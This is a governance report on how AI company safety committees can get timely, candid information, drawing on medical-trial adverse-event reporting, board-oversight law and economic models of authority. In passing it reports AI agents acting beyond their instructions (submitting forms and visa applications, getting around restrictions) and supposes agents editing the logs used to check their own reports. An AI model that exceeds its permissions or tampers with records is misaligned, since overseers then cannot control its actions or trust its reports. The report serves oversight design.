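Publicity can discourage reporting too. The Philadelphia and visa incidents hurt nobody and probably did not meet California's threshold, so Anthropic may have had no duty under that law to report them. The task force responded by calling the conduct "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted the task force's first "action". Another developer with a similar incident in its logs might decide that saying nothing is safer, although the task force also warned that it would not tolerate delay.

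GovAI's *Improving frontier AI incident reporting regimes* calls for early, candid reports. Legal protection is one way to get them, and other industries have tried several forms of it. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but the exemption does not stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

A 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure goes further by keeping the reports it requires, and documents written solely to prepare them, out of evidence in court. The underlying logs and emails remain available to plaintiffs. A similar rule for AI would let an engineer report "we think our agent did this" without that statement becoming evidence in court, while a victim could still prove the case from the company's records.

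An American pilot who unintentionally breaks an aviation rule and reports it to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, provided there was no crime or accident. The protection depends on reporting quickly, which is its main attraction for AI. But the system also relies on removing names from reports, which would work badly for AI because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company a report came from.

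Legal protection for reports may make it harder for people harmed by an AI system to learn what happened, particularly if the report contains the only clear account of a complicated failure. A company might also deliberately put its most damaging analysis into protected documents. And if reporting removed the penalty as well as the embarrassment, developers would have less reason to prevent incidents. These objections are strong against general immunity from lawsuits, but weaker against a rule that keeps a first report out of court without changing the company's liability or access to the logs and witnesses.

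It is also unclear how much protection would speed up reporting. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, and a promise of immunity would not have helped it find something it had not looked for. Protection might make companies more willing to search old logs, since they would have less to fear from what they found, but there is no good evidence yet on how large this effect would be for AI developers.

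Inside a company, the same worry can lead staff to send every incident report through the legal department before the committee sees it. Lawyers may be able to keep the reports confidential in a later lawsuit, but their review takes time and tends to remove the speculation that members most need to hear. The committee can ask for the bare facts within a day and let the lawyers review the fuller analysis afterwards. Members can decide whether an agent should keep running overnight without knowing who might be liable, but they need to know what it did and whether it can do it again.

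## What medical research shows about reporting to committees

Doctors who test new treatments have had to report to oversight committees for decades, both on a schedule and in emergencies. Some urgent reports have come late or not at all, and others have been uninformative. In American gene-transfer trials in the 1990s, one oversight body received on time less than 6% of the urgent reports it was owed. A 2015 audit of urgent reports from cancer-drug trials found that 86% contained nothing useful to the regulator.

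### Who approves a trial and who watches the results

A research ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, must approve a study before it begins. Its members weigh the risks and check what researchers will tell participants. They normally review the study again each year and can suspend their approval, which stops the work at their institution. Raub (2000), a senior official at the US health department, told the Senate that each committee needs at least one non-scientist and one member from outside the institution. He also said many committees had too much work and too little authority.

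A data monitoring committee follows the results of a clinical trial while it is running. In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors do not know who is getting the new drug. According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* (2024), this committee is often the only group that can see the results for each treatment. It typically meets a few times a year and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, but the decision is up to the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial.

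The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research conducted without patients' consent, as Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, requires one for large late-stage trials.

The research ethics committee can therefore stop a study but sees little of the data, which goes instead to a data monitoring committee that can only advise. The FDA can halt a trial without the agreement of either committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a power to halt, like a research ethics committee. It is harder to find a committee at an AI company that, like a data monitoring committee, regularly sees results that management has not summarised.

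### Which events are urgent

An adverse event is any medical problem that a patient has while taking the drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The doctors running the trial report serious ones to the sponsor immediately. The sponsor's staff then ask three questions:

- Was the event serious, meaning that it caused or threatened death, hospital treatment, lasting disability or something comparable?
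- Is there evidence that the drug caused it?
- Was it unexpected, meaning that the sponsor's brochure for the trial's doctors does not list it, or lists only something milder or less specific?

If the answer to all three is yes, the sponsor must send an urgent report to the FDA and to every doctor running the trial. The sponsor can report everything else later in a summary.

| Report | Recipient | Deadline |
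|---|---|---|
| Unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused | FDA | 7 days |
| Other serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused | FDA and the trial's doctors | 15 days |
| Unanticipated problem that puts participants or others at risk | Research ethics committee | "Promptly" |
| Summary of the most frequent and most serious events, with a list of deaths | FDA | Yearly |
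| Progress report for renewed approval | Research ethics committee | Usually yearly |

The 15-day limit matches California's for AI incidents and raises the same question of when the period begins. FDA's *IND Application Reporting* counts the 15 days from when the sponsor first receives the information. The regulation, in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, counts them from when the sponsor determines that the event qualifies, which can be later. The seven-day limit for deaths and life-threatening reactions runs from first receipt.

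Some dangers show up only when cases are compared. If an elderly patient in a trial has a heart attack, nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible, but 20 heart attacks among patients on the drug and five in the control group would be a warning. Draft guidance from HHS, the health department, therefore separates events that can justify a report on their own from those that staff must analyse together. A serious reaction already listed in the brochure does not normally need an urgent report, but sponsors must make one if it becomes significantly more common.

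### A rule for when to stop

A data monitoring committee that checks the results repeatedly is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. Researchers usually call a difference between two groups significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If members apply this test four times during a trial of a drug that has no effect, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 13%.

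A group-sequential rule keeps the overall risk at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The evidence is measured by z, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance typically produces. For a single look, the threshold is 1.96. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a rule in 1979 that is very strict early in the trial and relaxes later. For look k out of K, the threshold is:

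threshold = c × √(K/k)

With four looks and an overall risk of 5%, c is about 2.02. Suppose a trial plans to have 400 patients in each group, and 18% of patients die on the drug compared with 10% in the control group:

| Look | Patients per group | Deaths on the drug | Deaths in the control group | z | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 18 | 10 | 1.63 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 200 | 36 | 20 | 2.31 | 2.86 |
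| 3 | 300 | 54 | 30 | 2.82 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 400 | – | – | – | 2.02 |

At the second look, z is above 1.96 but below the stricter threshold, so the trial continues. It stops at the third look, after 18 more patients have died on the drug and ten more in the control group. Waiting for better evidence therefore led to eight extra deaths. Stuart Pocock's 1977 rule uses the same threshold at every look, about 2.36 in this case, and one more death on the drug would have pushed z past it at the second look. Many committees accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and members can recommend stopping before the results reach any threshold.

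Early safety trials are usually too small for this kind of statistics, so they use stopping rules based on counts of events. These rules need no calculation, but someone still has to apply them. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (2000) describe a planned haemophilia trial with six patients, whose stopping rules applied if any two patients had moderate toxicity or one had severe toxicity.

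### The trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died

Jesse Gelsinger had a mild form of a genetic disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia. In September 1999, aged 18, he took part in a University of Pennsylvania trial that used a disabled virus to carry a working gene into the liver. According to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*, the researchers were looking for a safe dose, so they divided 18 participants into six groups and gave each group a higher dose than the last. Gelsinger, the final participant, received the virus on 13 September and died four days later from a massive immune reaction to it.

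The FDA, NIH's advisory committee on gene transfer and the research ethics committees of two hospitals had all approved the trial. It also had a clear stopping rule. If two patients had Grade II (mild) toxicity, the trial would go on hold until the FDA and both research ethics committees accepted an explanation. A single case of Grade III toxicity or worse would halt it.

FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) alleged that James Wilson, the trial's sponsor, did not stop the study after two participants had Grade III liver reactions. It also compared his annual reports to the university's research ethics committee with the medical records:

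| Report | What it told the committee | What the FDA found |
|---|---|---|
| August 1997 | "0" participants had adverse effects | All of the first three had Grade I or II reactions |
| August 1998 | No significant toxicity from the treatment | One participant had a Grade III liver reaction in June |
| August 1999 | No serious adverse effects | Six more participants had Grade III toxicities |

Wilson disputed many of the allegations. In 2005 he, two colleagues and their institutions settled with the government without accepting the allegations, and the university paid $517,496.

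The 1998 report shows that a summary can mislead even when it includes a table. The table covered only the first 48 hours after each infusion, so it did not show that one participant's liver enzymes reached Grade III by the fourth day. Wilson replied that later annual reports had corrected the figures. The FDA answered that the committee had already had to consider higher doses without the corrected figures. The last report was submitted 35 days before Gelsinger received the virus.

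It is unclear whether accurate reports would have saved him. The earlier reactions were not life-threatening, and when the FDA learned of at least one Grade III case, it required an extra participant in that dose group rather than ending the trial. But a halt would have given the overseers a reason to look at the whole study. They might then have noticed other problems, such as participants who did not meet the entry criteria. According to the FDA, one participant's ammonia level was 91 the day before infusion, above the limit of 70.

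### Hundreds of late reports

NIH required researchers to report every serious adverse event in a gene-transfer trial immediately, whatever the cause. After Gelsinger's death, it asked everyone using the same type of virus for their safety data. Patterson (2000), who ran the responsible NIH office, told the Senate that a working group had reviewed more than 70 trials with over 1,200 participants.

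California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* says the reports that came in described 691 serious events, 652 of which NIH had never seen. Researchers had therefore reported only 39 (5.6%) as required. Patterson said that most of the events resulted from the patients' illnesses, from other drugs or from known effects of the viruses. But some of the events deserved attention at the time. Steinbrook describes a trial at another centre that stopped in June 1999 after three of its first six participants, all terminally ill with cancer, had died. NIH did not learn of this until after Gelsinger's death.

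Raub testified that the FDA had received its reports on time, so many researchers had told the FDA but not NIH. The FDA's rules on commercial secrecy prevented it from simply publishing what it knew, whereas NIH's job included informing other researchers and the public.

The difference has at least two explanations. One is that NIH's advisory committee had lost its power to approve trials. Some researchers said they thought the duty to report had ended with that power, although NIH's letters to them stated otherwise. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist at Georgetown University, told the Senate that researchers no longer took the committee seriously, California Healthline reports. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) also takes the view that the loss of power had made the committee's advice seem unimportant. The other explanation is publicity. Some researchers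 admitted that public reports of deaths could frighten a company's investors, and reports to the FDA did not carry that risk.

The FDA began passing reports to NIH every week and required sponsors to submit plans for monitoring their trials. NIH wrote to researchers, telephoned them, visited institutions and proposed to bring its reporting criteria closer to the FDA's. In 2004 the two agencies opened a shared database where researchers could report events. The University of Pennsylvania increased the staff of the office that supports its research ethics committees from five to 23.

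These changes probably helped, but there is no later count to compare with the 39 out of 691. The clearest improvement came from NIH's request for data, which produced hundreds of missing reports in about four months, after the standing duty to report had failed to do so for years.

### Too many urgent reports

The FDA received too many safety reports about cancer drugs. Its cancer office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 48 a day. In 2010 the FDA tightened its definitions so that sponsors would send only useful reports, but the number of reports per drug under study then rose slightly.

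RAPS's *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative* describes a random sample of 160 urgent reports from 2015 that FDA staff later examined. In 54% of the reports, the sponsor had already listed the reaction as expected. Only 38 reports met all three criteria for an urgent report, and 16 of those described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients even without the drug. That left 22 informative reports, or 14% of the sample. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 20%, but even 20% would mean that four out of five reports were of little use.

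Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, attributed part of the problem to anxiety about failing to report something. In WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting Rule* (2022), he says the main reason is that judging an event is difficult, especially for a small company with no safety experts. Incentives also favor reporting too much, because a sponsor that leaves out an important event may face a penalty, while one that sends a useless report mostly wastes other people's time.

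Another FDA official, quoted in Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*, said the volume of reports made real warnings "much more difficult to detect". It also caused problems for research ethics committees. In the 1990s, according to CancerNetwork's *Reporting Only Unanticipated AEs*, drug companies began sending them reports of serious events from every site testing a drug, not just the committees' own sites. Charles Bennett, a cancer researcher, compared reports to one committee with patients' charts. In Relias Media's *Study finds adverse reports inaccurate in cancer trials*, he complained that members had to make decisions based on reports that were about 40% complete.

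NIH's gene-transfer committee argued about the same trade-off in March 2000, at the height of the scandal over missing reports. A working group wanted researchers to report all serious events, even expected ones, within 15 days. Other members objected that the committee would miss important reports among the rest, and that it might be to blame if it received a warning and did not act at once. The members did not reach agreement.

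The FDA has responded by asking sponsors to do more of the analysis themselves, with people who have the right expertise looking at events together before deciding what to send. This should reduce the number of uninformative reports, but it gives the sponsor more influence over what the regulator sees. Judging by the 2010 rule, better definitions may not change much if staff still feel safer sending everything.

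### Which lessons apply to AI

A trial protocol sets out in advance what the researchers will do and what would make them stop. Developers have test plans too, but an agent can do things the plan doesn't cover, as when Anthropic's instructions failed to rule out submitting forms. An AI ethics committee can still agree on a stopping rule before a test begins. The Pennsylvania trial suggests that the people running the test should not be the only ones who count the events, because they have the most to lose from a halt.

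The drug rules' distinction between expected and unexpected events needs more care when applied to AI. Removing expected reactions would have cut the FDA's reports by more than half. But if a developer has published that its agents sometimes get around restrictions, another case counts as "expected" even though it may be serious. The committee could accept a monthly count of known misbehaviour, as long as the developer immediately reports a marked rise in the rate or a more harmful case.

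Drug sponsors also struggle to decide whether the drug caused an event, since sick patients often get worse anyway. Cause is usually easier to establish with AI, because logs can show which agent sent a form or opened a file. An AI committee can therefore set aside the question of cause, which produces much of the uncertainty in medicine, and ask whether the agent had permission.

A developer can create a control group by giving an old and a new model the same tasks. Committee members could then use a group-sequential rule to decide whether the new model breaks limits more often, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a violation. AI companies lack a common severity scale like the one cancer researchers use, which runs from 0 to 5.

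However, statistical thresholds don't suit the worst events. Waiting for a third look can be reasonable when a drug might save lives and the harm is uncertain, but it makes no sense after an agent has broken into another company. The rule used in early trials, where one severe event is enough to halt the trial, is a better model. The Pennsylvania researchers treated 18 people in about two years, so someone had weeks between most infusions to apply the rule. A developer may start thousands of runs in an hour, so an automatic circuit breaker would have to apply it.

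Legal oversight is much weaker for AI. A drug sponsor needs permission to begin a trial, and the FDA can halt the trial or bar an investigator from future ones. California's SB 53 does not require a developer to get approval for an internal test. An AI ethics committee that cannot halt work resembles NIH's committee after it lost its approval role, and staff may treat reporting to it as optional. A committee inside a company can at least keep reports confidential, which removes one of the reasons researchers gave for not reporting.

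The largest difference from medical research is that some AI agents can edit the records used to check their reports. The FDA could compare Wilson's reports with laboratory results because the laboratory had produced them separately. If an AI agent writes the summary of its own work and can also edit the logs, both could be wrong in the same way, and an inspector who compared them would find no discrepancy. Checking reports against original records therefore works for AI only if the agent cannot change those records.

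An AI ethics committee could easily copy medicine's two best checks on reporting. The FDA sampled the reports it had received and found that most were useless, but this check could not have revealed missing reports. NIH found the missing reports by asking for the underlying data. Each year, the committee could review a sample of its urgent reports to see how many contained information members could use, and ask several teams for all their records from a chosen week. If most of the reports are useless, members can narrow the criteria for urgent reports. Narrowing them would make matters worse, though, if the records contain events that should have reached the committee.

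## Why the committee depends on the people it oversees

A committee with the power to halt a release still gets most of its facts from people who want the release to go ahead. Economists have modelled this problem since the 1990s and found that closer supervision can make staff less willing to investigate, and that a tougher board may receive less information. The law does not help much, because Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, requires directors to try to set up a reporting system but does not require that the system work.

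### The right to decide and control over the decision

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal holds formal authority and an agent works for the principal. We call them the committee and the manager to avoid confusion with AI agents.

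The two can carry out one of several projects, such as different ways of testing or releasing a model. The projects all look alike until someone investigates. The committee learns everything about them with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The manager does the same with probability e. An informed committee picks the project it likes best. An uninformed one accepts whatever an informed manager proposes. If neither knows anything, nothing goes ahead. The expected payoffs are:

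committee: E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of the committee's effort

manager: E × β × b + (1 − E) × e × b − cost of the manager's effort

B is what the committee gains from its favourite project, and b is what the manager gains from his. α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the two sides' interests match. If α is 0.6, the manager's favourite project is worth, on average, 60% as much to the committee as its own favourite.

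Suppose E is 0.1, e is 0.9, α is 0.6 and B is 100. The committee makes its own choice 10% of the time. The manager's proposal goes through 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and no project goes ahead in the remaining 9% of cases. Before costs, the committee's payoff is 58.6, with 10 from its own choices (0.1 × 100) and 48.6 from the manager's proposals (0.81 × 0.6 × 100). The manager picks 89% of the projects that go ahead, although the committee has the right to overrule him every time.

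The committee's behavior is sensible because refusing everything would give it nothing, and picking a project blindly could be disastrous. Its payoff depends heavily on whether the manager wants similar things. With the same E and e, the payoff is 82.9 if α is 0.9 and 26.2 if α is 0.2.

The model assumes that accepting an informed manager's proposal is better for the committee than doing nothing. This is doubtful when the proposal is to release a dangerous AI model. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the relevant projects would leave the principal worse off than doing nothing, she can withhold approval until the agent shows that his proposal is not that one. She needs evidence she can check, because otherwise she is still relying on his word. A committee can therefore use a veto to get information as well as to block a release. Zico Kolter's testimony that the Safety and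 Security Committee (SSC) has delayed models by asking for more data fits this quite well.

Overload and urgency both shift real authority to the manager. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with little time before a product becomes obsolete investigates briefly or not at all. They give the example of a thesis examiner who gets involved only once the document is finished and then more or less has to accept it. They also suggest that a subordinate whose project the principal would dislike may submit it late to leave less time for checking. A committee that receives a safety report the evening before a launch therefore has reason to read it more closely than usual.

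### How closer supervision can reduce initiative

The manager investigates because the committee may adopt his proposal, so his work is worth less to him the more often the committee decides for itself. In the model, he increases his effort until its marginal cost equals (1 − E) × b, so his effort falls as E rises.

In a simple version, his cost is b × e²/2, and e then equals 1 − E. With α and B as before, the results are:

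| Chance that the committee is informed | Chance that the manager is informed | Manager's proposal goes through | Nothing happens | Committee's payoff before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 9% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 21% | 59.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 65.0 |

Tripling the committee's knowledge from 10% to 30% would raise its payoff to 67.8 if the manager kept up his effort. Because he cuts back, the payoff rises only to 59.4, and the committee still has to subtract the cost of the extra investigation. These numbers are invented, and a manager who cared about the work for its own sake would cut back less. But something similar could happen at an AI company. If an engineer spends a week investigating a strange alert and designing a safeguard, and the committee replaces it with its own design, the engineer may well spend less time on the next alert.

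Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement. In those cases, closer checks improve behaviour. Whether staff logged every alert is a question of this kind, so a committee can inspect the reporting as closely as it likes. It should overrule technical proposals more sparingly. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior can protect initiative by building a reputation for intervening only in important matters.

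### Why a tougher board may hear less

In the same model, the manager volunteers information that makes the committee's own investigation easier only if β is greater than e. In the example where e is 0.9, the committee's favourite project would have to give him more than 90% of what his own would. Otherwise he does better by keeping quiet. A manager whom nobody can overrule has no such reason to withhold information.

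Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, apply a similar idea to company boards, which both advise the chief executive and monitor him. A chief executive who shares what he knows gets better advice, but he also gives the board what it needs to interfere. Roughly, he shares if:

value of better advice ≥ extra chance of losing control × net cost of losing control

Suppose the person a board oversees gains 6 from the better advice he gets by sharing information, and loses 20 if the board takes over the decision. Sharing with a fully independent board raises the chance of a takeover by 40 percentage points, and this increase is proportional to the board's independence. With full independence, his expected loss from sharing is 8, which is more than he gains, so he doesn't share. With half as much independence, the expected loss is 4, so he does. In this example, he stops sharing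 once independence passes 75% of the maximum.

Above that point, the board is more determined but knows less. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board. But a fully independent board is best if the chief executive cares little about control. If he cares about it a great deal, he may be open only with a board so compliant that shareholders would prefer an independent one, even though he would tell it nothing.

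Adams and Ferreira discuss two ways to address this problem. One is better disclosure, so that the board depends less on what the chief executive chooses to tell it. The other is to have one group advise the chief executive and another monitor him, as in Germany, where companies have a management board and a separate supervisory board. The chief executive can then be open with his advisers because they cannot overrule him. But the supervisory board may hear very little, and Adams and Ferreira assume in their model that the advisers do not pass on what they learn.

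OpenAI has something like this division. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises management, and the SSC can order a halt. Staff may be more candid with the SAG because it can't stop their project. If the SAG passes everything to the SSC, the SSC is better informed, but staff have less reason to be candid with the SAG. Mandatory reporting would avoid some of this problem because the SSC would depend less on what staff volunteer.

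Nobody has tested the prediction about silence very directly, and Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that doing so would be difficult. The American gene-transfer trials of the 1990s suggest the opposite, since some researchers thought they no longer had to report to NIH's committee once it lost its power to approve trials. The model assumes that managers want the board's advice, and those researchers may not have wanted the committee's. Taking away a committee's powers is therefore not a reliable way to keep it informed.

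### What Delaware law expects of directors

The legal duty goes back to Caremark, a healthcare company that pleaded guilty to mail fraud and had to pay about $250 million. Shareholders sued to recover the money from the directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement in *In re Caremark Intern. Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), and its opinion set out a duty for directors to try in good faith to make sure that the company has a system for getting information to them. Lawyers call lawsuits over this duty Caremark claims, and plaintiffs rarely win them.

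A shareholder lawsuit over the ice cream maker Blue Bell succeeded, at least at the first stage. In 2015 a listeria outbreak killed three people, and the company recalled all its products. According to *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular process for discussing it and no protocol for hearing about it. They also alleged that managers had received warnings during a crucial period, while the board had received no material information about food safety. A lower court dismissed the case because it thought the shareholders were really complaining about how well the controls worked. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system at all for monitoring food safety.

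According to JD Supra, the court in the Blue Bell case did not accept an arrangement that left managers to choose what the directors heard about food safety. Blue Bell's managers had discussed operations with the board, but Skadden (2019) recounts the court's reply that managers at any company will probably raise some operational issue at a board meeting.

Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim against them go ahead (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that no rule required management to pass on safety complaints. Employees' concerns went to internal groups that had no link to the board. Management chose when to send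 the directors information, and most of it was about production. The board did not hold a call about the first crash until more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional.

In both cases the courts assumed for the time being that the allegations were true. Boeing then settled for $237.5 million and reforms, including a board committee on aerospace safety.

The duty demands very little beyond this. The Blue Bell court explained that plaintiffs usually lose because they have to concede that some system existed, such as a relevant committee, regular reports or outside monitors (quoted in Simpson Thacher, 2020). The system also does not have to produce a prompt response. In a ruling on the pharmacy chain Walgreens, the judge held that a complaint about a board doing too little, too late was incompatible with bad faith, which a Caremark claim requires (Delaware Courts).

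Boeing's later history shows that a reporting system can be lawful and still far from informative. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and had not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August 2026. By then Boeing had everything that Blue Bell had lacked. The safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Under a reporting rule, directors were meant to learn of significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The board received what Zurn calls "copious reporting" on suppliers, debris left in aircraft, repairs and record-keeping.

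Much of that reporting had nothing to do with the causes of the blowout. The workers had made no record of removing the bolts, so nobody above them could have reported it. Zurn's decision seems fair to the directors, who had plainly tried, but it is less reassuring for passengers, or for an AI committee that takes a long monthly report as a sign that it is well informed.

The duty has other limits that matter for AI companies. It binds directors and, since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, senior officers, who have to pass serious warnings upward. It does not bind outside advisory boards or ordinary staff committees. Shareholders enforce it on the company's behalf, usually after the company has lost a lot of money. Harm to the public counts only indirectly. Courts are also much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring breaches of the law than for misjudging a business risk, and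 an agent's odd behaviour may well count as business risk unless a law covers it. California's SB 53 probably strengthens the duty a little because it turns some safety matters into legal obligations.

### What OpenAI's former directors said they were not told

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they wrote that his lack of candour was hindering the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities", but they gave no examples. Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave some in a May 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show*. She said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that directors could therefore hardly tell how well those processes were working.

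Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection. OpenAI has described his ownership of the fund as a temporary arrangement that gave him no financial interest. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in *The Economist* that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

By then, the new board had received the results of an independent review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns. The law firm WilmerHale had conducted the review, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm also found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

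These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the reviewers examined why the directors dismissed Altman and whether they had to, while Toner described what information the directors had. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive who they think has withheld information from them, even if no product is unsafe. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the reviewers assessed each of Toner's examples. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is really hard to know how well a company is governed when it does not have to publish much.

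In 2025, the journalist Keach Hagey reported another case, in which Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before its release without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. According to Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors found out because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting.

### Meta's cross-check programme

Meta's Oversight Board had a similar problem, even though the company had given it binding powers. Under its cross-check programme, the company gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other selected users extra review before removing them. In a transparency report in October 2021, the board wrote that the company, then called Facebook, had not been "fully forthcoming" about the programme.

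Earlier that year the company had asked the Oversight Board to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump and to advise on how to treat political leaders. Cross-check probably covered many such leaders, but the company did not mention it until members asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through the ordinary process. The company then told them that the programme applied to a "small number" of decisions. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, from leaked documents, that it had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

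The company conceded that its wording could mislead, explaining that the number looked small to teams handling millions of decisions a day. This may well be true, and it is a good reason for a committee to ask for the figures themselves instead of a description of them.

Of the 156 questions covered by the Oversight Board's report, the company had answered 130 fully and 12 in part, and had declined 14. The 83% rate of full answers does not account for questions that members did not know to ask. After the leak, the board examined the cross-check programme properly. In December 2022 it published 32 recommendations and found that the programme served the company's business interests more directly than the human rights commitments it was supposed to uphold.

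### Three reasons why news does not arrive

These cases have different causes, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

Some people deliberately withhold information they know the committee would want. Toner alleges something close to this in her account of the safety processes, though Altman disputes it. More forms and deadlines do little to prevent this, because the person withholding the information is also the one filling in the form. A committee needs information that management does not control, such as reports from whistleblowers and auditors. It can also refuse consent until it has seen evidence it can check, and the company can punish proven concealment. Punishing silence alone would work less well. Adams and Ferreira point out that directors may not know what information they need, and a chief executive with nothing to report is also silent.

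Probably more often, staff do not realize that something matters. Taylor and Summers' account of ChatGPT fits this description, as does Facebook's explanation of its "small number". Work that staff do every day stops looking remarkable to them, so the committee can miss something important even when everyone is honest. The remedy is to rely less on staff's judgment of what is important, by using triggers based on what an agent did and tests with planted cases. Boeing ran such tests by hiding objects in aircraft to see whether inspectors found them. Punishing staff in these cases would be a mistake, because frightened staff would send the committee everything, as drug companies did with the FDA.

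In other cases nobody has the job of telling the committee. Blue Bell's managers had warnings but no protocol for passing them to the board. Boeing's internal safety groups had no link to the directors before the crashes. OpenAI's directors learned of the test in India through a chance conversation. This cause is the easiest to remove. The company needs a reporting rule that names a sender and a recipient, and an occasional drill to check that messages get through.

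After learning of something late, members can work out the cause with a few questions:

| Question | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Was it anyone's job to tell us? | Assign a route upward | Ask the next question |
| Did that person see that it mattered? | Improve triggers, training and tests | Ask the next question |
| Did that person try to tell us? | Investigate possible withholding | Find out where the message stopped |

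The order is deliberate because members who begin by suspecting concealment will often be wrong, and staff they have wrongly accused will be less open next time. A clear reporting route also makes concealment easier to prove, since a manager who deliberately kept quiet has broken a rule and can't say that nobody had asked him to report. None of this helps if nobody recorded the event, as with the bolts on the door plug.

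## Sources of information that do not run through management

An ethics committee can learn about a company's AI systems from the committee's own staff, internal auditors, company employees, outside evaluators, regulators and courts. Management can still obstruct most of these sources, because it controls the computer systems and usually the budget. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, though OpenAI's evaluators got less access than its chief executive had promised.

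### Staff who answer to the committee

The most direct solution is for the committee to employ a few analysts with standing, read-only access to the company's logs. If the analysts have to request each file, management learns what the committee is interested in and decides what to send.

In the earlier example of a million runs a month, triage rejected about 992 alerts, of which 1.8 were serious. Re-reading them all at 15 minutes each takes the committee's analysts 248 hours a month, roughly the work of one and a half people. If the analysts are as accurate as the company's engineers but make different mistakes, they recover 80% of the serious cases that triage rejected, and the committee hears about 8.6 of the ten serious runs instead of 7.2. The analysts can't recover the run that the monitor missed, but they can find out which systems have no monitor.

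OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) probably does not have analysts like these. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the foundation had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors. Under the California memorandum, the company must give the foundation personnel and resources free of charge, but the detailed support agreement is not public. Staff on loan from the company might also hesitate to criticise managers who could later decide whether to promote them.

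Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This suggests that he thinks of safety mainly as the company's job. It doesn't prove that the SSC works without staff, because he was answering a question about safety researchers.

The main public change since then is that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he would serve on the SSC and hoped to provide "expertise and assistance". He can probably question a technical report in more depth than most directors, but he cannot read thousands of alerts. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the memorandum, still expressed doubt that the committee had enough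 resources.

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could settle the question. The memorandum requires a public report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by early September, and no report appears to have come out since. Not For Private Gain wants the report to give figures for the SSC's funding, staff and access to OpenAI's technology, and to explain how the company told the committee about safety incidents.

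### Internal auditors

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to the managers whose work they check. Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* argues that AI developers should have them too. It says they could find weak risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

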